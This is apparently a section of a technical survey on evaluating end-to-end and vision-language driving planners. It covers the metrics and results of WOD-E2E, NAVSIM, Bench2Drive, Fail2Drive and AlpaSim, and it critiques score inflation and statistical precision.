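NAVSIM's filter removes trivial scenes, but most of what remains is ordinary traffic. NAVSIM also needs labels for everything the car could hit, and a flock of birds on the road may not be labelled. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Waymo dataset built to address both problems. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, with eight camera views, ego status and a navigation command.

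A search of Waymo's driving logs for rare scenes used fixed rules and a language model. The categories included roadworks, animals or debris on the road, vehicles cutting in and cyclists losing control. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then rejected 70% of the scenes it found, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving.

A person picks the moment when the car must make a decision. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, a program reduces them to a dozen or fewer, and trained raters choose three. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for being unsafe, breaking traffic law or reacting late, and 1 for braking needlessly or being inefficient. Raters can deduct more if several faults coincide, but at least one of the three paths must be acceptable.

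The agent's plan then receives a Rater Feedback Score (RFS) based on how close it is to these paths. A plan gets a rated path's full score if it stays within set limits, which at higher speeds are 4 metres ahead or behind and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. Beyond these limits, the path's score is multiplied by 0.1^(*r* − 1), where *r* is the error divided by the limit, using the direction with the larger ratio. The RFS is the average of the best match among the three paths at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

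This score accepts more than one good answer, but it doesn't check for collisions. Suppose the raters gave 10 points to a path that stops 5 metres behind the truck. A plan that ends 6 metres ahead of that path puts the car a metre inside the truck, but it can still get the full 10 if it is only 3 metres ahead after three seconds and 6 metres ahead after five. If it is already 6 metres ahead after three seconds, *r* is 1.5 at that point, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 there and 10 after five seconds, or 6.6 on average.

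Xu and colleagues tell the annotators to choose a moment when the recorded car has already started to act, for example when it begins to brake. The agent's ego status may therefore hint at the right decision, so the ego-status baseline from nuScenes would be worth running here too.

On the hidden test set, the VLA Poutine scored 7.99, HMVLM 7.74 and AutoVLA 7.56. Swin-Trajectory, a small model without a language model, scored 7.54, nearly the same as AutoVLA. Poutine's training reward was the RFS and AutoVLA's was displacement error, which probably explains part of the gap, though they also differed in training data and prompts. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between RFS and displacement error across 19 submissions.

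*Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports a score of 7.96 on 438 validation scenes, against 7.91 for the best earlier model. It is hard to say how much a 0.05-point lead matters. When Xu and colleagues improved their own baseline with rare training scenes, more cameras and several sampled plans, the three changes together added only 0.25 points. Their main quantitative evidence that the RFS measures something useful is that the score rose with each change, but they did not test whether the model drove better, even in simulation.

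### Driving on memory

An ego-status network, which plans without seeing the road, scores only 66.4 on navtest, so NAVSIM seemed to have stopped blind planners from scoring well. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) examines how much of a high score depends on seeing the current traffic. Its planner uses information about what a place usually looks like, but not about who is there now.

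Löwens and colleagues started from DrivoR, which turns its camera images into 64 "tokens", short lists of numbers that summarise the scene. One part of DrivoR proposes paths from these tokens and the car's own status, and another picks the best path. They ran DrivoR's image encoder over all the training drives and stored the tokens with the car's position and heading. This memory takes up 6.3 gigabytes.

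At test time, MemoryDrivoR gets no images of the scene. It looks up to ten memories from within 20 metres of the car's position, with at most one per drive. A small network adds each memory's position relative to the car and compresses the memory from 64 tokens to 8. The rest of the planner works as before, after some further training on memories. Most of the memories come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, so they can show a junction, a crossing or a place that is often congested, but not a truck that has stopped there that day.

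MemoryDrivoR, which uses memories instead of cameras, scored 91.1 on navtest. DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. Replacing the memories with a detailed road map gave 86.6, so road layout accounts for most of the benefit, and the memories apparently also provide some information about typical traffic. With only one memory per scene, the score was still 89.8.

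The main loss was in progress, which fell from 90.0 to 86.0. Progress has a weight of 5/12, so this drop accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.6 points between the two planners. The collision-avoidance score, NC, barely fell, from 99.0 to 98.3, and Löwens and colleagues give two reasons for this. MemoryDrivoR drives slowly where traffic is often dense, and a slow car meets fewer others in four seconds. The recorded ego status also often shows that the human driver has begun to brake. If the memory then contains a crossing ahead, the planner can keep braking without detecting whether the light is red or a pedestrian is waiting.

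The gap was 2.7 points in scenes with a vehicle ahead, 2.4 in dense traffic and 0.9 with cyclists, although one might expect more interaction to widen it. In 135 scenes with merging vehicles, MemoryDrivoR scored slightly higher than the planner that could see them.

A planner might also score well because it memorised the test streets from its training drives. Löwens and colleagues tested this with the ordinary, camera-based DrivoR by removing all Pittsburgh drives from its training data and testing it only in Pittsburgh. On version 2, the score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. A similar test with two CARLA towns made almost no difference (61.0 and 61.2). Memorised streets are therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's results. But testing in a new city does not remove the weakness they found in NAVSIM, because a planner can still detect the road layout with its cameras and ignore the traffic.

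The same three versions of DrivoR give very different results when the car's decisions affect what happens next. RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators built from real recordings, and Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short routes in CARLA.

| Test | Cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM 1 (PDMS) | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM 2, two stages (EPDMS) | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open-loop (PDMS) | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
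| RealEngine, closed-loop (PDMS) | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users (PDMS) | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM (its own driving score) | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive (Driving Score) | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

The RealEngine rows are the most direct comparison, because the first two use the same scenes and short horizon. Memories are as good as cameras in the open-loop test, but in closed loop the planner soon loses the human driver's ego status and falls 16 points behind. When the simulator adds road users that were not in the recording, memories are worse than nothing, presumably because they make the car keep driving. These tests are small, with 14 scenes and 21 added-actor cases.

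On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, so the first ego status contains no hint. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, and its largest losses included scenarios with pedestrians, cyclists and sudden obstacles. HUGSIM shows that a closed loop alone is not enough. The gap there was only 4 points, on drives that last up to 56 seconds but come from 12 mostly straight routes.

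MemoryDrivoR needs the car's exact position, which NAVSIM does not normally provide, so no ordinary entrant could have used this method. With position errors typical of consumer devices, its score fell to 86.9. The result shows that camera-based planners could ignore traffic and still get much the same NAVSIM scores, not that they do ignore it. Löwens and colleagues could not run the test on WOD-E2E because that dataset does not include positions.

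### Where current VLAs stand

The table lists recent results on the NAVSIM 1 scale. The scores for DriveWorld-VLA and ReCogDrive appear in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason.

| Planner | Kind | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | Simple rule | 20.6 |
| Ego-status network | No view of the road | 66.4 |
| AutoVLA | VLA | 89.1 |
| ReCogDrive | VLA | 90.8 |
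| MemoryDrivoR | No view of the current scene | 91.1 |
| DriveWorld-VLA | VLA | 91.3 |
| GeoVLDrive | VLA | 91.8 |
| DrivoR | Camera-based, no language model | 93.7 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |
| TerraTransfer++ | Camera-based | 95.5 |

The VLA in *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) scores 2.31 points higher than an earlier one, AdaThinkDrive. If AdaThinkDrive scored 90.3, as the survey lists, the new model scores about 92.6. So the best VLAs now score slightly higher than the planner that drives from memory, while AutoVLA and ReCogDrive score slightly lower. All of them trail the best camera-based planners.

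Differences of a point or less between VLAs mean little. In tests by Dauner and colleagues, three training runs of TransFuser, an older planner, scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, though they differed only in their random starting values. The five best earlier methods that Fu and colleagues compared scored within 0.83 points of each other.

Some papers also let the model produce several plans and use the correct answers to pick the best. Fu and colleagues found that choosing the best of six raises the PDMS by 0.90 to 1.34 points. In one of their models, 42% of this gain came from 1.2% of scenes, in which the best and worst plans were less than a metre apart but differed by at least 50 points. Such jumps are unavoidable because the formula gives zero to a plan that crosses the edge of the road by a few centimetres. A real car has no correct answers to choose by, so only the score for a single plan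 matters.

The same model name can refer to different results. *EponaX* lists AutoVLA at 80.5, which is its score without reinforcement learning, a further stage of training by trial and reward. The usual figure is 89.1, and picking the best of several plans adds 3.0 to that.

An evaluator can learn more from NAVSIM by degrading the images. When Fu and colleagues halved the brightness, AutoVLA's score fell from 89.5 to 80.4, while the smaller ReCogDrive model lost only half a point. Blur lowered their scores by 5.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. Simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of 55 pairs of models in the rankings. Such drops in score are evidence that the images influence the plan, but not that the model uses them to detect traffic, because blur also hides the edge of the road.

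For a VLA, a PDMS around 91 is evidence only that, starting from where a human driver had put the car, the model usually plans four seconds of driving that stay on the road, make reasonable progress and avoid traffic that does not react. The model could score this well without detecting the truck if the human had already begun to brake. The score also doesn't measure how long the model takes to plan. KE:SAI points out that a planner can do well on NAVSIM even if it is too slow for a car or needs more memory than a car typically has. The ranking may also differ on another test. On Bench2Drive, AutoVLA is ahead of ReCogDrive, by 78.8 to 71.4.

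## Letting the agent drive in a computer-built world

In a simulator, the agent continues from wherever its last decision took it, not from where a human driver had been. Researchers have tested language agents in simple programs that move rectangles along a road and in whole towns built with a game engine.

### Simple traffic simulators

highway-env is a small open-source simulator in which every car is a rectangle on a flat road. Simple rules make the other cars brake for traffic ahead and change lane when it helps them. The agent chooses one of five manoeuvres: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

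Wen and colleagues tested DiLu, their 2023 text-only agent, in this simulator. For the stopped truck, such an agent might read that it is in the right-hand lane at 15 metres per second, that a vehicle 40 metres ahead has stopped, and that a car in the left lane is 20 metres behind. It might then pick "slow down". SUMO, a simulator from the German Aerospace Center, covers whole road networks with junctions and traffic lights, and a language agent can control one of its vehicles in much the same way.

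These programs run quickly and need little computing power, and they suited early tests of whether a language model could make sensible driving decisions at all. However, they leave out most of what makes driving hard. The agent does not have to find other vehicles in an image or steer the car. Highway-env has no pedestrians or bad weather. DiLu's score counts only the decisions made without a collision, so a car that stays behind a slow lorry can get the maximum of 30.

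### CARLA

CARLA, first released in 2017, uses the Unreal game engine to draw towns with buildings, weather, traffic and pedestrians. The agent receives images from simulated cameras and, in some designs, LiDAR or radar measurements. It returns steering, throttle and brake values, or a path that a controller converts into those values. CARLA usually pauses while the agent computes, so slow computation doesn't lower the agent's score.

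Scripts create the hazards. In one scenario, a pedestrian behind an object steps into the road when the agent's car gets close, so the agent encounters the pedestrian whether it drives fast or slowly. A replayed recording could not guarantee this. The surrounding traffic also reacts to the agent's car.

According to *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026), LMDrive (2024) was the first language agent with its own closed-loop test. In that test, called LangAuto, the agent had to drive through CARLA's towns by following navigation instructions in ordinary language. LangAuto measured how well the agent drove, but not whether the model understood the scene.

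The second version of CARLA's official leaderboard has much harder scenarios, on routes of 7 to 10 kilometres. In mid-2024, its entrants scored less than 10 points out of 100. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the low scores to the scoring rule as well as the difficulty, because the rule multiplies the score by a penalty factor for each infraction. An agent that runs one red light per kilometre, at a factor of 0.70 each, and makes no other mistakes scores 100 × 0.70¹⁰, or 2.8, on a 10-kilometre route. The same drive would average 95.5 if it were split into 67 routes of 150 metres, because ten routes would score 70 and the rest 100.

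### Bench2Drive and its two scores

Bench2Drive, now the usual CARLA test for language agents, has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long. They cover 44 types of scenario, with five routes per type in different places and weather. In two of the types, a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the agent has to move into a lane of traffic going the same way or into the oncoming lane, depending on the type. Other scenarios involve cyclists, roadworks, merging and drivers who run red lights.

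The score for one route is

Driving Score = *R* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed and each *p* is the factor for one infraction. In the 2024 rules, the factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting anything else, and 0.70 for running a red light or failing to give way to an emergency vehicle. The benchmark reports the average over all routes. The success rate is the share of routes that the agent completes in time without any infraction.

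An agent that reaches its destination but hits a car and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42, and the route does not count as a success. The penalties in *DriveHierarchy* are much harsher, so driving scores from the two tests are not comparable.

Agents that fail in different ways can also get the same Driving Score. Suppose the stopped truck is 90 metres into a 150-metre route. One agent stops behind it and never moves again, so the simulator ends the run after 180 seconds. That agent has completed 60% of the route and scores 60. Another agent scrapes along the truck, drives on to the destination and also scores 60. Both runs count as failures in the success rate, so only the list of infractions shows which agent crashed.

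Unlike the older open-loop tests, Bench2Drive is very hard for a planner that gets no view of the road. AD-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's own past motion, completed none of the 220 routes successfully. Open-loop error was also a poor guide to small differences in driving performance between the camera-based planners. UniAD's paths were closer to the recorded ones than VAD's (0.73 against 0.91 metres), but its Driving Score was slightly lower (37.7 against 39.4).

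### Current results

LinkVLA, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, has the highest Driving Score for a language agent. It represents words and points on the road as entries in a shared vocabulary. BLUE, from Ling and colleagues, has the highest success rate. It adds to SimLingo a small network that controls when the model writes out its reasoning.

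The table compares them with other agents. Most figures come from Ling and colleagues. AlignDrive's comes from the public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, which is undated and lists neither LinkVLA nor BLUE. The figures for the two planners that are given the exact position of everything come from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026).

| Agent | Kind | Published | Driving Score | Success rate |
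|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMLite-F2D | Fixed rules, exact positions | April 2026 | 97.0 | |
| PlanT 2.0 | Learned, exact positions | 2025 | 92.4 | |
| LinkVLA | VLA | March 2026 | 91.0 | 74.5% |
| BLUE | VLA | June 2026 | 90.6 | 76.2% |
| AlignDrive | No language model | Undated | 89.1 | |
| BevAD | Six cameras, no language model | 2026 | 88.1 | 72.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras, no language model | 2025 | 86.8 | 69.1% |
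| SimLingo | VLA | 2025 | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR, no language model | 2024 | 84.2 | 67.3% |
| AutoVLA | VLA | 2025 | 78.8 | 57.7% |

The best VLAs score about two points higher than the best planners without a language model, but they scored lower on NAVSIM. Whether rankings carry over between tests is a separate question.

LinkVLA and BLUE have Driving Scores of about 91 out of 100 but still fail about a quarter of the routes. Since a successful route scores 100, BLUE's failed routes average (90.58 − 76.18) / 0.2382, or about 60, which is the score for completing a route but hitting one vehicle on the way. Further progress on Bench2Drive will therefore be easier to see in the success rate than in the Driving Score.

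Some of the progress may come from better training data. Jia, Yang and colleagues published two million labelled frames so that researchers could train on the same material. The frames record the driving of Think2Drive, a program with access to the simulator's exact state. BLUE and many other recent agents instead learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program. In the main comparison by Ling and colleagues, the ten agents trained on data from PDM-Lite scored between 78.8 and 90.6, and the eight trained on data from Think2Drive scored between 45.8 and 86.8. The agents also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

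Agents score lower on longer routes. On Longest6 v2, another CARLA benchmark, BLUE scores 36, TransFuser++ 23, SimLingo 22 and HiP-AD 7. Part of the drop comes from multiplying penalties, but that can't explain why HiP-AD completes only 56% of the distance while TransFuser++ completes 71%. HiP-AD did better than TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive's short routes.

### Testing models that answer in words

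LinkVLA and BLUE produce paths for the car to follow, but many VLMs produce only text. To test those models, an evaluator has to add a program that turns the text into driving commands, and this program affects the result.

Bench2Drive-VL asks a VLM questions while it drives. At regular intervals, the model receives camera images or a map-like view from above and answers questions about important objects, traffic signs, possible collisions and the need to brake. It answers the last question by choosing one of eight directions, such as "change lane left", and one of four speed commands, which a controller then carries out.

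The correct answers come from DriveCommenter, a program that reads the exact state of the simulation and can supply them even after the model has made a serious mistake. If the car has left the road, the right answer is to steer back or, if there is no road to return to, to stop and wait for help. If the car is in the wrong lane, the right answer includes which way to change lanes and whether to wait for a gap. Datasets of human driving contain few such situations. Worse errors also lose more points, so "accelerate" loses the most when the right answer is "stop".

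Jia, Shao and colleagues tested three small models: Qwen2.5-VL (3B), Gemma 3 (4B) and InternVL3 (2B). Qwen2.5-VL with camera images got the best Driving Score, 58.9. DriveCommenter scored 100 on the same test, so the routes were solvable. The models scored up to 63 out of 100 on whether the car needed to brake, but no more than 8 on which vehicles it might collide with and how. They may have learned that braking is often right without being able to identify the danger.

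The paper also concludes that answering a chain of linked questions made the models drive worse than answering the questions separately. But the chain lowered the Driving Score in only three of six comparisons and raised it in the other three, and most of the average loss comes from Gemma. Every success rate is either 0% or 20%, which suggests that each model drove only five routes. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so the test is more useful as a method than as a ranking of these models.

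An evaluator who uses Bench2Drive-VL should also measure how much the controller contributes. If the model's answer contains no usable command, the car continues along its route at its current speed. A program that outputs "accelerate" once and then nonsense would keep driving, so its score would be a good baseline.

In *BENCH2ADVLM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested four VLMs built for driving: DriveLM, Dolphins, EM-VLM4AD and OmniDrive. Each wrote its decision in words, and a second, general-purpose model translated the words into steering, throttle and brake values. The second model was either LLaMA-3 (8B), which processes only text, or LLaVA-1.5 (13B), which also processes the images. It either wrote the values freely or chose them from a fixed list.

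On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, with ten repeats, the best combination had a success rate of 13% and none had a Driving Score above 44. With a fixed list of controls, Dolphins succeeded on 10.0% of routes when LLaMA translated and on 2.7% when LLaVA did. When the researchers let DriveLM add a speed to its instructions, its success rate rose from 9.1% to 12.5%. The low scores therefore reflect both models in each pair, and a better interface might raise them without any change to the driving VLM.

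Zhang and colleagues also created 220 "threat" scenarios, one for each ordinary route, to find situations that were hard for the particular VLM being tested. They asked that VLM what was happening, what might soon affect the scene and what the car should do. A general-purpose model merged the answers into a description of a dangerous scene, and another program built that scene in the simulator.

In the text of the paper, the average fall in Driving Score is 26.1%, but in the tables the average is about 13% and the largest fall is 26%. For all 16 combinations of models and settings in the tables, the fall is also a whole-number percentage to within rounding, such as 22%, 12%, 5% or 18%, which separate measurements would almost never produce. The threat results need checking against the logs of the individual runs before anyone relies on them.

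### Familiar scenarios and unfamiliar ones

Bench2Drive's training set covers the same 44 scenario types as its test. An agent that passes the roadworks scenario might have learned that lanes can be blocked, or it might have learned to change lane whenever it sees CARLA's orange cones, and its score would be the same either way.

Gerstenecker and colleagues designed Fail2Drive to tell these apart. It has 100 pairs of short routes in one large CARLA town. The first route in each pair contains a standard scenario, and the second keeps the same location and traffic but changes one thing. For example, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or trucks block both lanes instead of one. The benchmark includes 17 new types of scenario, and its rules forbid training on them.

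All seven learned agents did worse on the changed routes. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, or 22.8% of its original value. The table shows results for three VLM-based or camera-based agents, TransFuser++, and the two planners with exact positions, each averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Orion (VLA) | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
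| SimLingo (VLA) | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (exact positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (fixed rules, exact positions) | 97.0% | 95.3% |

SimLingo lost 24 points, more than either HiP-AD or TransFuser++, so its pretrained VLM did not prevent the drop. Orion lost the fewest points of the learned agents, but it also started with the lowest score in the table. PDMLite-F2D shows that the changed routes are solvable, but it is not an example of good generalisation, because the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

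The individual failures are more informative than the averages. The researchers scored each scenario by the harmonic mean of Driving Score and success rate, which is zero if either is zero. When they removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, even though the planner still received the sign's exact position. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main sign instead. Both agents seem to have learned to recognise particular objects rather than a blocked lane.

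The hardest changes required behaviour that was rarely needed in the training scenarios. When the whole road was blocked, the agents should have stopped and waited, but they often kept driving. In another scenario, a wall stood across the road. Most versions of the wall showed a life-size photograph of a road, and one showed plain bricks. The scores of HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 all fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned its path along the road in the photograph and described a car in the photograph. TransFuser++ hit the wall although its LiDAR could detect it.

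SimLingo also did badly behind a group of people walking along the lane, hitting them in 87% of runs. Its written commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. It had apparently learned from its training scenarios to treat anything moving slowly ahead as a vehicle.

Some skills did transfer. The agents usually still braked for an unfamiliar object crossing the road, with an average loss of only 7% in such scenarios, and they mostly ignored objects that were not in their way. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. This failure may be less serious than it appears, because SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

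Fail2Drive is good evidence that familiar scenarios inflate scores in CARLA. It doesn't measure how often an agent would fail on a road, because the researchers chose the changes for their difficulty, and some, such as a photograph of a road, are rare in real driving. The method is easy to apply to the stopped truck. An evaluator can keep the location and traffic the same and replace the truck with a trailer, a fallen tree or a truck parked sideways. The benchmark's software includes tools for creating such variants and a rule-based driver for checking that they are solvable.

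### How large a difference must be

A success rate from 220 routes estimates how often the agent would succeed on similar routes. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of *n* routes, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 70% of 220 routes, this is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 220), or about 6 percentage points. BLUE leads LinkVLA by 1.6 points, or fewer than four routes.

Driving the same 220 routes again does not reduce this error, because the sample of situations stays the same. Repeats measure how much the result changes when only chance events in the simulator or the agent differ. Ling and colleagues report a spread of 2.1 points around SimLingo's success rate of 67.3%, and of 0.6 points for BLUE over three runs. An evaluator should report both the spread between runs and the margin of error from the number of routes.

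Comparing two agents route by route is more precise than comparing their averages, since many routes are easy or hard for both. Suppose two agents get the same result on 180 of 220 routes, and one wins 22 of the remaining 40 while the other wins 18. The lead is 4 routes, or 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so it could easily be chance. This calculation requires the result of every route, which is a good reason to publish them. Ling and colleagues have released their logs.

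Small differences within a paper need the same caution. Wang, Liu and colleagues credit one detail of LinkVLA's training with a gain of 1.8 points in success rate, or four routes. When they gave LinkVLA navigation commands instead of target points on the map, its Driving Score rose from 91.0 to 91.3, but it succeeded on three fewer routes. They report one figure for each version and don't report how much the results varied between runs.

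Scores for individual skills are even less precise. Bench2Drive's "give way" skill covers two scenario types, or ten routes, so each route is worth 10 points. LinkVLA, BLUE and SimLingo all score 50%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 76%. The two scenarios with a parked vehicle in the lane also have ten routes in total, and even success on all ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. An evaluator would have to build many more variants of these scenarios to support the claim that an agent handles a stopped truck at least 95% of the time.

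Changes to the scoring rules can matter more than any of this. The table compares Driving Scores from the original version of the Bench2Drive paper with those on the later leaderboard.

| Agent | June 2024 paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| DriveAdapter | 42.9 | 64.2 |
| VAD | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| UniAD-Base | 37.7 | 45.8 |
| TCP-traj | 36.8 | 59.9 |

TCP-traj gained 23 points and moved from last place in this group to second, although its success rate only rose from 26.8% to 30.0%. A likely reason is the penalty for driving too slowly, which multiplied the score by 0.70 in the 2024 rules, while later papers report speed as a separate efficiency score. The factor for running a red light also varies. It is 0.70 in the 2024 paper and 0.8 in Bench2Drive-VL, so the route with a collision and a red light would score 42 under the first and 48 under the second. A published score should therefore come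 with the benchmark version and the full list of penalties.

Copying a competitor's score from its paper is also risky. Fu and colleagues ran the published weights of two driving VLAs on Bench2Drive and got lower scores than the papers reported: 77.0 instead of 78.4 for UniDriveVLA, and 72.4 instead of 74.2 for DriveMoE. When they trained DriveMoE themselves, it scored 73.8. Researchers should confirm a new agent's lead of a point or two by running both agents in the same installation of the simulator.

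Whether an agent ranks first also depends on which agents it is compared with. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a Driving Score of 81.2 for its VLA, AgentWorld, the highest in its comparison. The comparison leaves out SimLingo, which scored 85.1 in 2025, and LinkVLA, which scored 91.0 in March 2026. Such a claim is worth checking against the leaderboard and recent papers on both language and non-language agents.

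A useful report might state, to use invented numbers, that an agent drove all 220 routes three times under the March 2026 rules and succeeded on 151, 154 and 157 of them. It would give the average success rate as 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points from the choice of routes, and add that the agent hit 38 vehicles and 2 pedestrians per run. If the report included the results for each route, another team could check whether its own agent drives better.

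## Letting the agent drive in scenes rebuilt from real recordings

In CARLA, an agent's driving affects what happens next, but a game engine draws its camera images. An agent trained on real images may fail there only because CARLA's images look different. Its developers can retrain it on CARLA's images, but then they are testing a different agent. Newer simulators rebuild real streets from recordings, so an agent can choose its own path, within limits, through scenes that look like photographs.

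### From a recording to a simulator

For each scene, the builders of the simulator do two things in advance:

1. They record a drive with cameras and usually LiDAR, and log the positions of the car and of other road users.
2. They fit a neural reconstruction to the recording. The usual method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of soft-edged, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program renders the blobs from the positions of the recording cameras, compares the result with the real images, and adjusts the blobs until the two agree. Other vehicles have their own blobs, so the simulator can move them.

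The agent then drives in a closed loop like the one in AETHER. At each step, the simulator renders the camera views from the car's current position, and the agent plans a path. A controller steers the car along that path, and a vehicle model, a set of equations for how a car responds to steering and braking, computes the car's new position.

Rendered images are good enough for most planners near the recorded path. In NAVSIM version 2, replacing real images with rendered copies barely lowered a planner's score. But the camera arrangement may differ from the one the agent trained with, in which case the simulator has to approximate the missing views.

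The controller can also cause failures that have little to do with how well the agent understands the road. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, to drive in the simulator AlpaSim. When openpilot's plans went straight to the controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes, because the controller began to steer when a plan required more braking than the car could deliver. Adding a program that kept the planned speeds feasible eliminated the spins.

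### HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey

The table compares three simulators of this kind. Most of the details come from *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of turns at junctions by largely the same team. AlpaSim has two rows because its scenes come from two datasets.

| Test | Source of the scenes | Length of a drive | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM | Four datasets, including KITTI-360, Waymo and nuScenes | Up to 100 s | Scripted vehicles in 81% of scenarios |
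| AlpaSim, Physical AI AV | NVIDIA's Physical AI AV dataset | 20 s | Log replay |
| AlpaSim, nuPlan | nuPlan | 5 s | Log replay |
| Odyssey | nuPlan, four cities | Up to 100 s | Log replay, with a separate reactive version |

HUGSIM, the oldest of the three, has 436 scenarios at four difficulty levels. Its score combines the share of the route completed with checks much like NAVSIM's for collisions, road keeping and time to collision. A drive ends when the car collides or is more than 10 metres from the recorded route.

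In a quarter of the scenarios, one of the scripted vehicles steers towards the agent's car to hit it. When Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drive, it scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios without scripted vehicles and 0.15 in those with them, so the HUGSIM score depends mostly on how an agent deals with scripted traffic. The replay averages about 0.29 across all scenarios, compared with 0.46 for the best models. This doesn't mean that the models drive better than people, because the replayed human cannot react to vehicles that were not there during the recording.

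On AlpaSim's Physical AI AV scenes, the score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more sideways from the route. Otherwise it is

score = min(*p* / 0.8, 1)

where *p* is the distance covered divided by the distance the human driver covered. Suppose the human stopped behind the truck after 28 metres. An agent that stops after 24 metres has a *p* of 0.86 and gets the full score. If the human instead changed lane and drove 200 metres, an agent that stops behind the truck after 28 metres has a *p* of 0.14 and scores only 0.18. Both agents drove safely, so an evaluator who is interested in safety should look at the collision counts too.

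Odyssey has 100 city routes and scores agents with a metric called RouteDS. A collision doesn't end the drive, so RouteDS favours agents that complete the route over those that drive cautiously. The route points given to the agent often lie outside the lane, so an agent can't do well just by following them, but they can also mislead an agent trained on accurate points.

### Limits of the reconstructed scenes

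A reconstruction is reliable only near where the cameras recorded the street. Further away, the simulator has to show surfaces that no camera captured, and the image may smear or have gaps. AlpaSim's 4-metre limit keeps the car close to the recorded path but restricts what the agent can do. If the human driver stopped behind a truck, the agent can move over one 3.5-metre lane, but it scores zero for moving over two, even if that is safe. Image quality far from the recorded path varies, and Gao and colleagues describe Odyssey's images as clean even there.

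Log replay penalises cautious driving here too. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added an automatic emergency brake to their VLA, GatedVLA, and the number of scenes in which another car hit the agent's car from behind rose from 15 to about 24 out of 150. These collisions do not count as the agent's fault, but they stop its progress. Starting late can also lead to being hit from behind. In AlpaSim, Gao and colleagues tried making Lao Siji stop where the human had stopped and wait just as long. This brought no measurable improvement, which they explain by saying that if the car then pulls away a little late, the replayed car behind hits it.

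AlpaSim's score also does not measure whether an agent obeys traffic lights, so an evaluator has to test this separately. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that the entry they describe in *AXE*, which learned from labels that did not include the state of the lights, can drive through a red one.

A video-generating world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the agent's action, could remove the dependence on a recorded path. But it may let a truck change size or disappear after it leaves the view, or shift the image by the wrong amount when the car turns. Before using such a simulator, an evaluator could feed it the steering and braking from recorded drives that it did not train on, and measure how far the vehicles in the generated video are from their recorded positions. This would not test the more important case, in which the agent does something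 the human driver did not do. To test that, the evaluator needs recordings of the same place with different manoeuvres, or tests on a closed track.

### The 2026 AlpaSim challenge

KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab organised a public competition in AlpaSim with two tracks. One uses Physical AI AV, with 1,700 hours of driving data, and the other uses the 120 public hours of nuPlan. The private test scenes come from the United States, six European countries and three Asian countries. Teams submit their software, and the organisers run it.

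The software must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second. The memory limit matters most for VLAs. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters, which alone take up 18.6 GiB at the usual two bytes each. GatedVLA, which builds on a VLM with 4 billion parameters, needs 11.6 GiB.

According to the competition website, NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organisers had to correct their scoring several times. An early version did not check whether cars on the nuPlan track left the road. In some scenes, even the recorded human path counted as a violation. In October, the organisers fixed an error that had wrongly marked cars as leaving the 4-metre corridor, and rescored all earlier entries. An evaluator can catch many such errors by first running the recorded human drive through the scoring program.

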